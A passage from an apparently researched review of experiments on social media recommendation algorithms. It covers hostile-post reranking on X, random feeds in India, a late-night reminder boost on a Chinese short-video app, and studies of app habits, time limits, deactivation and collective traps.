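The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted a person's feed as it loaded. A language model then gave each political post one point for each of eight warning signs, such as hostility towards the other party or support for political violence. Posts with four or more points counted as hostile. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In another, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that fitted the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group, which kept its normal feed. The study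 ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and the researchers used the first three days to measure people's normal behaviour.

People then rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.1 points, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that come close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, though a shift of about two points is small for an individual.

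Adding a hostile post may affect people more than removing one. Participants normally saw about 17 a day. Down-ranking removed about 15 of these and up-ranking added about four, yet the two effects were about the same size. Nyhan and colleagues had raised a similar possibility about their Facebook study, in which they chose to reduce like-minded posts because increasing them might have done harm. In Piccardi's study, however, the extension removed hostile posts of every kind but added only those that matched the person's politics, so the added and removed posts were not directly comparable.

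The experiment gives little information about lasting change. The final survey came the day after the treatment ended, and the researchers say they did not test whether the effect persisted. Small surveys inside the feed showed that hostile posts made people angrier and sadder at the time, by about four or five points out of 100. In the final survey, people reported no significant difference in the emotions they had felt on social media over the past week. The researchers take this to mean that the feelings were short-lived, although people may have had trouble remembering them.

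People who saw fewer hostile posts did not use X significantly less. However, the study was too small to measure engagement well, so this is not good evidence that a platform could make its feed friendlier without losing engagement. In the group that saw more hostile posts, people reshared 1.07% of posts, about twice the 0.52% in its control group, but even that difference was not statistically significant.

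### The sale of Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. The sale looks like a natural experiment on existing users, since a new owner took control of their feeds without asking them. If their opinions or habits changed afterwards, the new ranking might be the reason.

The sale of Twitter is a poor experiment on ranking because every user got the new owner at the same time, leaving no group for comparison. The new management also changed the platform in other ways, and some users left. If the average political post moved to the right after the sale, existing users might have become more conservative, or their views might have stayed the same while liberals posted less and conservatives posted more. To tell these apart, researchers would need to follow the same people from before the sale to well after it, including those who stopped posting.

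A change in the ranking should mainly affect people who use the ranked "For you" feed, while a change in what people post would affect users of both feeds. If users of the ranked feed changed more after the sale than users of the chronological feed, that would point to the ranking. The evidence would be only suggestive, because people choose which feed they use and, as Gauthier and colleagues showed, the algorithm influences whom they follow and therefore what they see in the chronological feed.

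Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment more than six months after the sale, so it can't measure the sale's effect. They cite research which found that the ranked feed Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content under the previous owners. The tilt they observed in 2023 may therefore have had less to do with Musk's takeover, the popular explanation, than with the kinds of post that attract engagement. Still, they expect a feed's effects to depend partly on what its owner wants, and they ran their experiment a year before Musk publicly endorsed Trump.

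### Why the results differ

The Piccardi study and the work on Facebook and Instagram tested different changes, so their results conflict less than Science Media Centre Spain suggests. The centre, which gathers expert comment on new research, presents them as contradictory. Guess and colleagues removed the whole ranking, which reduced uncivil posts but increased political ones. Uncivil posts were rare on Facebook, at about 3% of what people saw, so halving them removed around four a day. Piccardi's participants saw about 15 fewer hostile posts a day, and the researchers had accepted only people whose feeds contained a reasonable amount of politics.

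The Meta and X experiments agree on the outcomes they both measured. Switching the whole algorithm had no detectable effect on affective polarisation on any of the three platforms. On X, it did change people's answers to questions about priorities and recent events. People may have less settled views on these than on the parties.

Measures of polarisation can also miss the effect of an algorithm that moves everyone slightly in the same direction. On a scale from −3 (very liberal) to +3 (very conservative), one person might be at −2 and another at +2. If both move one step to the right, to −1 and +3, their average distance from the centre is still 2 and the gap between them is still 4. Neither measure of polarisation has changed, although both people are more conservative.

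Timing could matter too. The Meta experiments covered the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when many voters had already made up their minds, and the emergency changes made the period even more unusual. The X experiment took place in a year without a presidential election. But Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings during the 2024 campaign, so an election season doesn't by itself stop political attitudes from changing.

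The platform probably matters. Political posts made up about half of the feeds that Gauthier's participants shared, compared with 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. X's "For you" feed also mixes in posts from strangers, whereas Nyhan and colleagues describe social media feeds as typically limited to accounts that people already follow. Facebook's ranking in 2020 therefore had fewer chances to introduce people to new political accounts, so any effect that works by changing which accounts people follow may have been much weaker there.

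Even so, switching the algorithm off had little effect on X as well, although switching it on had an effect in the same weeks and on the same questions. The Meta experiments' null results can therefore be explained without a difference between platforms. The experiments on all three platforms support the conclusion that a few weeks or months without the algorithm does not measurably change established users' political attitudes.

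The effects of first getting an algorithm are much less certain, because the evidence comes from one platform, one summer and 1,206 people who had opted out of the default feed. Nyhan and colleagues call for experiments on new users, and Gauthier and colleagues call for tests of switching the algorithm on elsewhere. A platform could do both by giving a random group of new members a chronological feed for their first few months. Comparing their opinions and follow lists with those of other new members would show the algorithm's effect before it has had years to shape them.

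## Random feeds and temporary boosts on short-video apps

A chronological feed removes the ranking but still reflects whom a person has chosen to follow. A 2023 experiment in India went further and gave about two million people posts drawn almost at random. It shows what people do when a feed stops reflecting their tastes. In 2022, a Chinese short-video platform tested a much smaller change, giving some users a better chance of seeing one extra video, and found that a feed can stay different for weeks after the change has ended.

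### Two million random feeds

Kalra (2023) registered the Indian experiment, in *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media*, as a test lasting about a month, but it ran from February to December 2023. The platform had almost 200 million monthly users. It resembles TikTok, except that many posts are images with text, and people share them through WhatsApp rather than with followers on the platform.

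The platform's usual system describes each user with a list of numbers that represent their interest in various features of posts. For about two million people, engineers replaced this list every day with random numbers close to the average, so these users all got a similar mix of posts, whatever they had liked before. About six million others kept the usual ranking and served as the control group. The posts treated users saw were less popular, with 58% fewer views on average than those the control group saw.

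Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, meaning rude or disrespectful ones, many of which attack India's Muslim minority. The table shows averages per person for the first month among 231,814 people who actively used the platform in Hindi.

| | Usual ranking | Random posts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on the app | 7.1 | 4.6 | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
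| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
| Chance of sharing a toxic post once seen | 4.0% | 4.7% | +18% |

People evidently valued the usual ranking, because without it they spent much less time on the app and less time on each post. They also shared far fewer posts of all kinds, but toxic sharing fell less than sharing in general. The 18% rise is an average that weights every user equally, even those who saw few toxic posts. Pooling all users' posts instead gives a rise of about 10%.

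The measure of toxicity is rough because it comes from Perspective, a Google tool that scores text. Kalra set a low cutoff to miss few hostile posts. When the cutoff was low enough to catch nearly all the posts that human raters considered hateful, only about a quarter of the flagged posts were hateful. At a much stricter cutoff, which flagged 0.3% of posts, toxic posts made up a slightly larger share of what people saw on the random feed than on the ranked one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about mildly unpleasant posts than about the worst ones.

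### Who left and who kept sharing

A random feed moves everyone's exposure to toxic posts closer to the average, so people who used to see few such posts see more, and people who used to see many see fewer. Kalra divided users into five groups by how much of their feed had been toxic in December 2022, before the experiment.

| Toxic share of earlier feed | Posts viewed | Toxic posts viewed | Toxic posts shared | Chance of sharing a toxic post once seen |
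|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0% | +35% | +3% | +7% |
| Second fifth | −6% | +5% | −9% | +12% |
| Middle fifth | −17% | −24% | −16% | +22% |
| Fourth fifth | −14% | −33% | −27% | +10% |
| Highest fifth | −23% | −49% | −34% | +47% |

The lowest group saw a third more toxic posts but did not share measurably more of them. The highest group saw half as many as before and shared a third fewer, because they passed on a larger fraction of those they found. (The increases in the last column are statistically clear only for the middle and highest groups.)

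The Oxford Internet Institute's *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), a summary of a talk by Kalra, attributes the fall in toxic views mainly to people with a strong interest in such posts using the platform less. But users in the group with the strongest interest viewed 23% fewer posts, and the toxic share of those posts fell by 28%, so the change in the feed mattered at least as much. In a later survey, treated users who had seen many toxic posts before the experiment reported spending more time on other video apps, but this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

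Kalra interprets these results as a sign that users' tastes are stable. People with little interest in toxic posts ignored the extra ones, while people with a strong interest sought them out or went elsewhere. Use of the search box rose, but searches led to only 0.01% of the posts people viewed, so those who sought out toxic posts mostly did so by responding differently to what the feed showed them.

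The sharing rate could have risen without any change in people's taste for toxic posts. Suppose a man forwards one angry political post to his family's WhatsApp group every evening. If his feed shows him five such posts, he shares 20% of them, and if it shows him two, he shares 50%. Nyhan's Facebook experiment found a similar pattern with posts from like-minded sources. The random feed also contained different toxic posts, which may have been easier or harder to share than those a personalised feed would have shown.

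Removing all personalisation changes much more than the number of toxic posts. In a more targeted experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, randomly hid only toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experimental feed that ranked down the most prolific posters and showed fewer toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. Much of the fall in use in India therefore probably came from losing the other benefits of personalised ranking.

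### What the figure of 0.16 measures

To estimate how far people follow their feeds, Kalra uses a model in which

s = q^θ × p^(1−θ)

where s is the toxic fraction of the posts a person shares, q is the toxic fraction of her feed and p is her own taste for such posts. If θ is 0, she shares according to her taste whatever the feed shows. If θ is 1, her sharing simply matches the feed. The estimate is 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.27. Halving the toxic fraction of someone's feed would therefore reduce the toxic fraction of what she shares by only about 10%, since 0.5^0.16 is 0.895.

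This seems to conflict with the main results, in which toxic sharing fell by 20% when toxic viewing fell by 27%, a ratio of about 0.7. But those figures are based on counts of posts, which fall when people spend less time on the app, while the model describes the mix of posts a person shares. That mix need not change if she shares less.

The estimate uses only treated users, rather than simply comparing the treated and control groups. It relates the change in each user's sharing since December to how toxic their feed was in December. All treated users moved to much the same random feed, so toxicity fell most for those whose feeds had been most toxic. If their sharing changed little more than that of other treated users, the feed must have had little influence.

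In Kalra's model, people follow their feeds because they treat them as a guide to what others in their social group find acceptable. Taste, p, is fixed, so the model cannot detect a change in it. If a month of milder posts had reduced someone's liking for toxic ones, the estimate of θ would include that change. The low estimate therefore suggests that any change in taste during the month was also small.

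Like the YouTube bots that copied real viewers, the model cannot explain where users' tastes came from. It assumes that the ranking already matched each user's taste before the experiment, so p is both the toxic fraction of her old feed and the toxic fraction of what she shared.

The model also assumes that people keep sharing the same mix of posts if their feeds don't change. Kalra tested this in the control group by using each person's sharing in December to predict their sharing two months later. A coefficient of 1 would mean complete stability. After correcting for chance variation, Kalra estimated a coefficient of 0.82 with a standard error of 0.09, about two standard errors below 1. Kalra does not consider this a rejection of stability, but the result is borderline. If some of the people with toxic feeds in December had only a passing interest in toxic posts, their sharing would have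 become milder anyway, and the true influence of the feed could be even lower than 0.16.

### After eleven months

The published figures on viewing and sharing cover only the first month of random posts, but the survey measured people's views after a much longer exposure. Telephone interviews began in January 2024 and reached 8,387 people, split about equally between the two groups. The groups' political attitudes did not differ, and the survey could rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points.

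This evidence is useful because few experiments have changed anyone's feed for so long. But the questions were about policies such as a wealth tax and affirmative action, and someone could stop liking insulting posts without changing her mind about taxes. Only about 40% of the people contacted took part. Treated users also lived among people with ranked feeds, who could still send them toxic posts on WhatsApp. The registered plan would have reduced this problem by assigning whole neighbourhoods and villages to the same kind of feed, but the final experiment assigned individuals.

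Kalra also has platform records for January to March 2024, after the random feeds ended, and describes long-term effects as future work. The Oxford Internet Institute's February 2026 summary repeats the main results but includes none from those three months. In April 2026, Kalra still listed the study as a working paper.

Even those records would be hard to interpret. If the platform kept updating its ranking system during the experiment, it had eleven months of data on how these people responded to posts it would not normally have shown them. When it resumed ranking their feeds, it may have used information about them that it didn't have about the control group. Any remaining difference in what they shared could be due to this system carry-over. The Chinese experiment suggests that carry-over can matter even when the original change is tiny.

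### The campaign that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Shilei Luo, Song Yao and Dennis Zhang, describes a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms in the spring of 2022. Twenty-eight actors, singers, comedians and other celebrities recorded clips of less than 30 seconds telling viewers it was late and time to go to bed. The platform wanted to reduce late-night use, partly because it thought tired users might eventually lose interest in the app.

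For a week, the platform added a small bonus to the ranking scores of these clips for a random 10% of users whenever they opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus didn't guarantee that a clip would appear, and it stopped once one did, so each treated user got at most one boosted clip. The platform serves the average person about 400 videos a day. Among the 200,000 people the researchers analysed, half from each group, 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

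During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks after the boost ended, then became indistinguishable from the control group's. Late-night use was still 3.6–6.9% higher throughout the eight weeks that the researchers tracked.

The randomisation appears to have worked. The two groups were alike beforehand, and treated users who never opened the app late at night during the campaign used it no more than their control-group counterparts. But the effect is surprisingly large for one short clip. The boost changed whether about 16% of the treated group saw a reminder, so if these people account for the whole effect, their late-night use rose by 93% of the overall average. That average includes the third of users who were never on the app at night. Relative to the average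 for the other users, the increase is about 60%, and a smaller percentage if those who saw a reminder were especially heavy night-time users.

### How one video could change a feed

The researchers explain the result with a three-period model. Before the campaign, the recommender underestimates how much some users like celebrity videos. It shows them few, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. Changing its policy carries a penalty, so small discrepancies don't lead to a change. The researchers use the term "inaction zone" for the range of evidence too weak to cause one.

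During the campaign, the boost shows a celebrity clip to people who would not otherwise have seen one. If they watch it, the system has new evidence about their interests. After the campaign ends, the system can use those responses to update its estimate of each user's interests and recommend different videos. People then continue to use the app more than before because the feed suits them better.

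A hypothetical example shows how one boosted clip could be enough to change a user's feed. Suppose the system estimates that she will watch 20% of the celebrity videos it shows her, and weights that estimate as if it had shown her 20 and she had watched four. It changes her feed only if the estimate moves by at least five percentage points. In an ordinary week it shows her two celebrity videos and she watches one, so the estimate rises to 5 out of 22, or 22.7%, and her feed stays the same. If the boost adds a clip and she watches that too, the estimate rises to 6 out of 23, or 26.1%. The system then shows her more celebrity videos, which lets it keep updating its estimate.

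The researchers could not see the system's model of each user or when it changed, so they had to infer the mechanism from what people were shown and what they watched.

### What changed in the feed

Feeds remained different after the boost ended. Over the following eight weeks, games took up 3.9% more of the treated group's recommendations than of the control group's, relative to a starting share of 3.92%. Anime's share rose by 2.5% and sports' by 1.3%, while cars lost 1.8% and books 2.4%. Across 38 categories, those that had appeared more often in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment tended to gain more. The researchers take this as a sign that the system had learned about an interest in celebrities and extended it to related subjects.

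However, celebrity entertainment, the category at the centre of this explanation, barely grew. Its share of recommendations rose from 2.03% to about 2.04% after the campaign, a relative increase of 0.6%. At 400 videos a day, that is one extra celebrity video every three weeks, averaged over the treated group. If the boost affected only the people whose exposure it changed, they got one extra every three or four days. Games gained much more, although the reminders had nothing to do with games.

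Time of day could also explain the shift, but the researchers do not test this. The platform uses the time when it ranks videos, and it may well recommend more games and anime late at night than in the morning. If treated users were on the app more at night, they would see more of these videos even if the system had learned nothing new about their interests. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hours would show how much of the shift remained.

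The timing of the shift also doesn't quite fit the three-period account. Games had already gained 3.85% during the campaign week, almost exactly as much as afterwards. If new profiles caused this, the system must have revised them within days, before the campaign ended. A change in when people used the app would have affected their feeds immediately.

To separate the feed from the viewer's response, the researchers write

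videos played = videos recommended × conversion rate

where the conversion rate is the proportion of recommended videos that people play. It rose in almost every category, both during the campaign and in the eight weeks after it. So people weren't only being offered different subjects. They were also more willing to watch whatever the feed offered.

The researchers attribute this to better choices within each category, such as a football fan getting clips of the team she supports. They considered whether the celebrity clips had instead acted as advertisements for celebrity content, which should have raised conversion rates most in related categories, but they found no clear pattern of this kind (p = 0.23). That counts against the idea that users had become more interested in celebrities in particular, but it doesn't show that the recommender had improved, because a person who has decided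 to stay up and watch videos may also play more of everything.

The model also predicts that the system learns most about people for whom it had a little evidence of interest in celebrities. When the researchers divided users into five groups by their earlier exposure to celebrity videos, recommendations of these videos increased most in the second and third groups, by 1.1% and 1.7%. But these increases were not significantly different from the near-zero effect in the group with the most exposure. The analysis also covered only the campaign week, so it gives little support to the explanation for what happened later.

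### Discovery, new tastes or late nights

The researchers think users' tastes stayed the same and the recommender gained information about those tastes. A difference in recommendations lasted for eight weeks after the boost ended, which supports this interpretation and is one of the clearest observations of system carry-over on a working platform. But the feed may have remained different partly because people kept behaving differently, so the recommendations alone don't show which came first.

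A single 30-second clip probably did not give people a lasting taste for celebrities, let alone for games. A new taste could have developed gradually if the clip changed the feed and the changed feed showed people videos they came to enjoy. The recommender would then have discovered an interest first and strengthened it later. The rise in conversion rates is consistent with this, but the total effect on use shrank over the two months, whereas a growing taste would tend to increase it.

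The clip might also have kept some people up late that week, perhaps because a favourite actor caught their attention, and they might have kept opening the app at the same hour. The researchers argue that a habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, not change the mix of 38 categories. That objection is weak against a habit of watching late, because changing the hour can change the mix. Such a habit would also explain why the effect was concentrated at night, outlasted the effect on total use and gradually faded.

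Live-stream viewing, which takes place on the same app but outside the short-video ranking, did not rise at any point. This is some evidence against a broader change in people, because if the celebrities had made them fonder of the platform in general, they should have watched more live streams too. But it doesn't rule out a habit tied to the feed, since people can habitually swipe through short videos without wanting to watch live broadcasts.

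The experiment may also have understated the effect, because both groups' behaviour helped train the same models. The researchers expect this problem to be small because only 10% of users were treated, with one boosted clip each.

### Giving both groups the same videos

A same-feed comparison could have distinguished these explanations. For a few days immediately after the campaign, the platform could have shown random samples of both groups the same unpersonalised videos at each hour of the day. The feed would have needed enough celebrity, gaming and sports videos to reveal any new liking for them.

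| Explanation | Choices from the same videos | Late-night visits on the same feed |
|---|---|---|
| The recommender discovered an existing taste | No difference | Back to the control group's level |
| Users acquired a new taste | Treated users pick more of the videos they have come to like | Could stay higher if the list satisfies the new taste |
| Users formed a habit of watching late | Little difference at any given hour | Higher at first |

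Several of these could be true at once. The test might show, for example, that two-thirds of the extra late-night use disappeared as soon as the feeds matched and the rest faded over a month. That would mean most of the effect had depended on the platform's recommendations and the rest had come from a change in its users.

An unpersonalised feed would annoy many people, as it did in India, and they might leave before showing what they preferred. The platform could instead have kept the usual ranking but deleted the campaign week from the records of half the treated users. If late-night use in that half fell to the control group's level but stayed high in the other half, what the system had learned that week must have kept the other half watching late. If both halves kept watching late, the users themselves would be the more likely cause.

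The timing of the test would matter with either method. A test on the first day after the campaign would measure the effects of one clip and a week of altered viewing, while a test in the eighth week would also measure the effects of two months with a different feed.

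## What quitting and time-limit experiments show about habit

The bedtime campaign couldn't show whether people kept watching late out of habit or because their feeds had changed. Experiments that pay people to use an app less, or to give it up for a while, test for habit more directly. If past use makes people want to use an app more, a few weeks of lower use should leave them using it less even after the payments stop.

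### A stock of past use

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as a combination of habit and poor self-control. Poor self-control means people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. A habit alone need not be harmful. For example, someone who keeps up with friends online may get more out of it the longer she does it.

Their model divides time into three-week periods. Let x be the number of minutes a day that a person spends on certain apps, and let s be her habit stock, a total of past use in which older use counts for less. In the simpler of the model's two versions, which give similar estimates,

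next period's s = ρ × (s + x)

x = b + λ × s

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the stock that carries over into the next period, and λ is the number of minutes that each unit of stock adds to her daily use. The remaining term, b, is how much she would use the apps if she had never used them before. It is higher if the apps are more appealing or more tempting, and lower if using them costs money.

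The researchers estimated ρ at 0.299 and λ at 1.15. The average participant in their experiment spent 153 minutes a day on the apps. These figures imply a steady stock of about 65, which adds 75 minutes a day, leaving 78 minutes for b. Suppose someone pays this participant to cut down by 56 minutes a day for one period.

| Three-week period | Habit stock | Minutes a day | Change from usual |
|---|---|---|---|
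| Before the payment | 65 | 153 | 0 |
| During the payment | 65 | 97 | −56 |
| First period after | 49 | 134 | −19 |
| Second period after | 55 | 141 | −12 |
| Third period after | 58 | 145 | −8 |

Her use doesn't return to 153 minutes immediately, because three weeks of lower use have reduced her habit stock. The gap then shrinks by about 36% every three weeks.

### Paid to use less

The estimates come from an experiment with 1,933 American adults between March and July 2020. The researchers recruited them through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phones or social media. An app on their Android phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random quarter of them could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over about three weeks, up to $150.

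While the payments lasted, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a fall of 39%. The difference was 19 minutes in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 18.1) in the next three weeks, about a fifth of the original effect.

The table matches these results because the researchers chose ρ and λ to fit them, so the match doesn't test the model. A better test would be whether the difference fell to 8 minutes in the third period, but the experiment had ended by then.

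Habit is only one possible reason why use stayed lower. Allcott and colleagues note that people may have learned something or let their online connections lapse. Their feeds may also have become duller, because after three weeks of light use a recommender has less information about a person's recent activity. The tracking app recorded how long people spent on each platform but not what they saw there, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of a weaker habit from that of a worse feed.

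Before the payments began, participants predicted that they would still use the apps less after the payments ended, and if anything they overestimated by how much. But they hardly acted on this expectation. They had heard about the payments three weeks in advance, and people who took their habit into account would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. According to the model, they would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day. In the second half of the waiting period, participants cut theirs by only 2 minutes a day.

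### Limits that people set for themselves

To measure self-control, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the phone closed the app. Most people then had to wait 2 to 20 minutes to extend their time, and some could not extend it at all.

Participants were not paid to set time limits, but 89% set at least one strict enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks of the experiment. Their use of the six apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. It would have fallen by about 53 minutes a day if they had always kept to their limits, so they must have extended them often. They spent about half of the time saved on other apps on the same phone.

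On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the time-limit tool for another three weeks. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for it. People also slightly underestimated how much they would use the apps, by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched the amount of use they had described as ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. Only 5% of people who took the first survey were already using an app to limit their phone use.

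The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps. This figure combines the results on limits with the habit model. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, and the researchers assume that this was the full direct effect of temptation. Lower use then reduces the habit stock, which reduces use further. The long-run reduction is

24.3 ÷ [1 − λρ/(1 − ρ)] = 24.3 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 48 minutes a day

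which is 31% of 153 minutes.

Half of this reduction is a prediction that the experiment did not confirm. According to the model, the effect of the limits should have grown from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to 33, 38 and 41 in the following periods. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. If habits don't respond to limits at all, the share due to self-control problems could be closer to 16% than 31%. But limits that people can extend probably don't remove all temptation, and most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave higher estimates.

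The estimate includes web browsers, which people use for many things besides social media, and it leaves out TikTok. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than usual.

Participants varied widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, reports that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones.

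Time spent on an app is a poor guide to who has a problem. Yang and colleagues trained a model to identify the TikTok users whom their questionnaire had classed as highly likely to be addicted. It performed only moderately well, with an F1 score of about 0.55 out of 1. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

### A month without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues studied people who left Facebook completely for four weeks. In autumn 2018, the researchers asked American users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for that long. They then paid a random group of those who would accept less than $102 to stay off until just after the midterm elections. The control group left for only a day.

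Leaving Facebook in 2018 gave people about an extra hour a day. They reported spending more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also knew less about the news, and the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' opinions on political issues was about 8% smaller than in the control group. Switching people to a chronological feed in 2020 had no measurable effect on how divided they were, so the 2018 difference may have come from losing Facebook's political content rather than its ranking. But the two experiments took place before different elections and used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

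People's demand for Facebook was lower after the month ended. A week later, 11% of the treated group still had their accounts deactivated, compared with 3% of the control group. After nine weeks, the figures were 5% and 2.5%. In a survey a month after the experiment, the treated group reported spending 12 fewer minutes a day on the Facebook app than the control group, which averaged 53 minutes.

The reported drop of 12 minutes, or 23%, is less reliable than the account records because many people were estimating their own use. Among iPhone users who reported the figure recorded by their phones, the drop was only 8% and not statistically significant. At the end of the month off, the treated group planned to cut down by 21% more than the control group, which is close to the 23% difference they later reported, so some of them may have reported their intended use instead of their actual use.

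The researchers also tested whether a month away changed how much people valued Facebook. At the start, they asked both groups how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook in weeks five to eight, and they asked again after the first four weeks. The treated group's price fell by $14 to $18, or about 14%, relative to the control group's.

This fall suggests that the month away affected people in a way they had not foreseen. Someone who knew that it would weaken her habit would have allowed for that in her first answer, so her price would have stayed the same. People may have found it easier to manage without Facebook than they had expected, which is a change in beliefs, or they may have failed to predict how their habit would change.

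However, the prices were not very stable. In the survey at the start, the treated group asked for much more money for weeks five to eight than for the first four weeks. Between those two answers, they had learned that they would receive $102 for the first four weeks. Allcott and colleagues think this offer acted partly as an anchor, as predicted ratings can. If the anchor's influence faded over the month, the true fall in value was less than 14%.

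In either case, Facebook kept most of its value to its users. About 80% of the treated group said that leaving had been good for them, but they still wanted a substantial payment to stay away for another month. They were also more likely than the control group to think that people would miss Facebook if they used it less. People can therefore value an app highly and still wish they used it less. The median person had originally wanted $100 to go four weeks without Facebook, far more than the $4.20 that people in the later experiment would give up for three weeks of time limits.

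### Where the time goes

A much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election measured what people do with their phones when they leave a platform. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to study 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the others $25 to stay off for the first week only.

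Some participants also agreed to let the researchers track which apps they used. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and spent all of that time on other apps instead. People typically spent a few more minutes on each of several alternatives, such as TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and web browsers. In 2018, by contrast, people who left Facebook had reported spending less time on other social media, but those figures relied on their memories.

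These results suggest that some habits are tied more to using a phone than to any one app. Someone who opens Facebook whenever she is waiting for a bus can easily open YouTube instead. Deactivation experiments therefore don't show how people behave without ranking systems, because many of the alternatives have ranked feeds too.

An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved slightly, by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.041 among those who left Instagram. On average, this is equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the number of outcomes they had tested. The effect of leaving Instagram was largest among women under 25, at 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

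Other experiments have found effects of a similar size. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of people who left Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election, combines its results with those of earlier experiments and estimates an average improvement in well-being of 0.05 standard deviations. In the 2018 data, the correlation between heavier Facebook use and lower well-being was almost three times as strong as the experimental effect, perhaps because unhappy people spend more time on Facebook.

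Even a small improvement in mood makes lower use after a break harder to interpret. Someone who feels better without Facebook has a good reason to use it less, whether or not her habit has weakened.

The people most attached to these platforms were less likely to take part. The 2018 experiment excluded anyone who wanted $102 or more to leave for four weeks, and the 2020 experiment accepted only people who would leave for $25 a week. Fewer than 1% of the people invited in 2020 completed the study. Neither experiment can show how people with the strongest habits would respond to a break.

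### The cost of leaving alone

People may also use an app heavily because their friends do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that many users are stuck on platforms they would prefer did not exist. A student with perfect self-control and no habit could still spend two hours a day on TikTok because she would feel left out if she stopped.

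In a 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues describe online experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked each student how much money she would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked about a mass deactivation, in which she and the other participants at her university would leave together. They promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university.

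On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to leave the platform on their own, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave. Instagram users wanted $47 to leave on their own and would have paid $10 for everyone to leave. About 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform's existence.

The average user stays on TikTok although she would rather nobody on campus used it. If life without TikTok on campus is worth $0 to her, being on it along with everyone else is worth −$28. Being the only one to leave is worth −$87, because she would have to be paid another $59 to leave while everyone else stayed.

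Poor self-control can't explain the difference between the two prices, because the student would lose TikTok under both offers. The offers differ only in whether other students lose it too. The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. Students placed a positive value on map apps even when everyone would lose them.

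The exact amounts are less certain. Students thought there was only about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would go ahead, so some may not have taken the offer seriously. The deactivation would also have left out friends at other universities and students who did not take part. The researchers think this made their estimates too cautious, since removing the platform completely would free people from more of the social pressure to use it.

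The trap and the habit model each explain some results that the other doesn't. In the 2020 payment experiment, people who had been paid to cut down were still using the app less more than three weeks after the payments ended. If social pressure alone had kept them on it, their use should have gone back to normal once the payments stopped, because their friends had been there all along. A person in a trap would also have little reason to set time limits for herself, since she is already making the best choice she can while others stay. Habit and poor self-control therefore seem to account for part of heavy use, and social pressure for another part.

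The two could also reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues point out in their 2026 brief that if one person's overuse draws her friends in, they may form habits of their own, which makes it harder for her to cut down. Their model leaves this out, and experiments on scattered individuals can't measure it.

Restrictions that apply to whole groups of friends could provide better evidence. A 2024 Australian law bars children under 16 from major social media platforms. By recording teenagers' phone use before and after they lose access, researchers could see whether it falls further when friends leave together than when one person leaves alone. They would need to count time on smaller services too, because the ban may push some teenagers towards less regulated ones.

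### From the app to the feed

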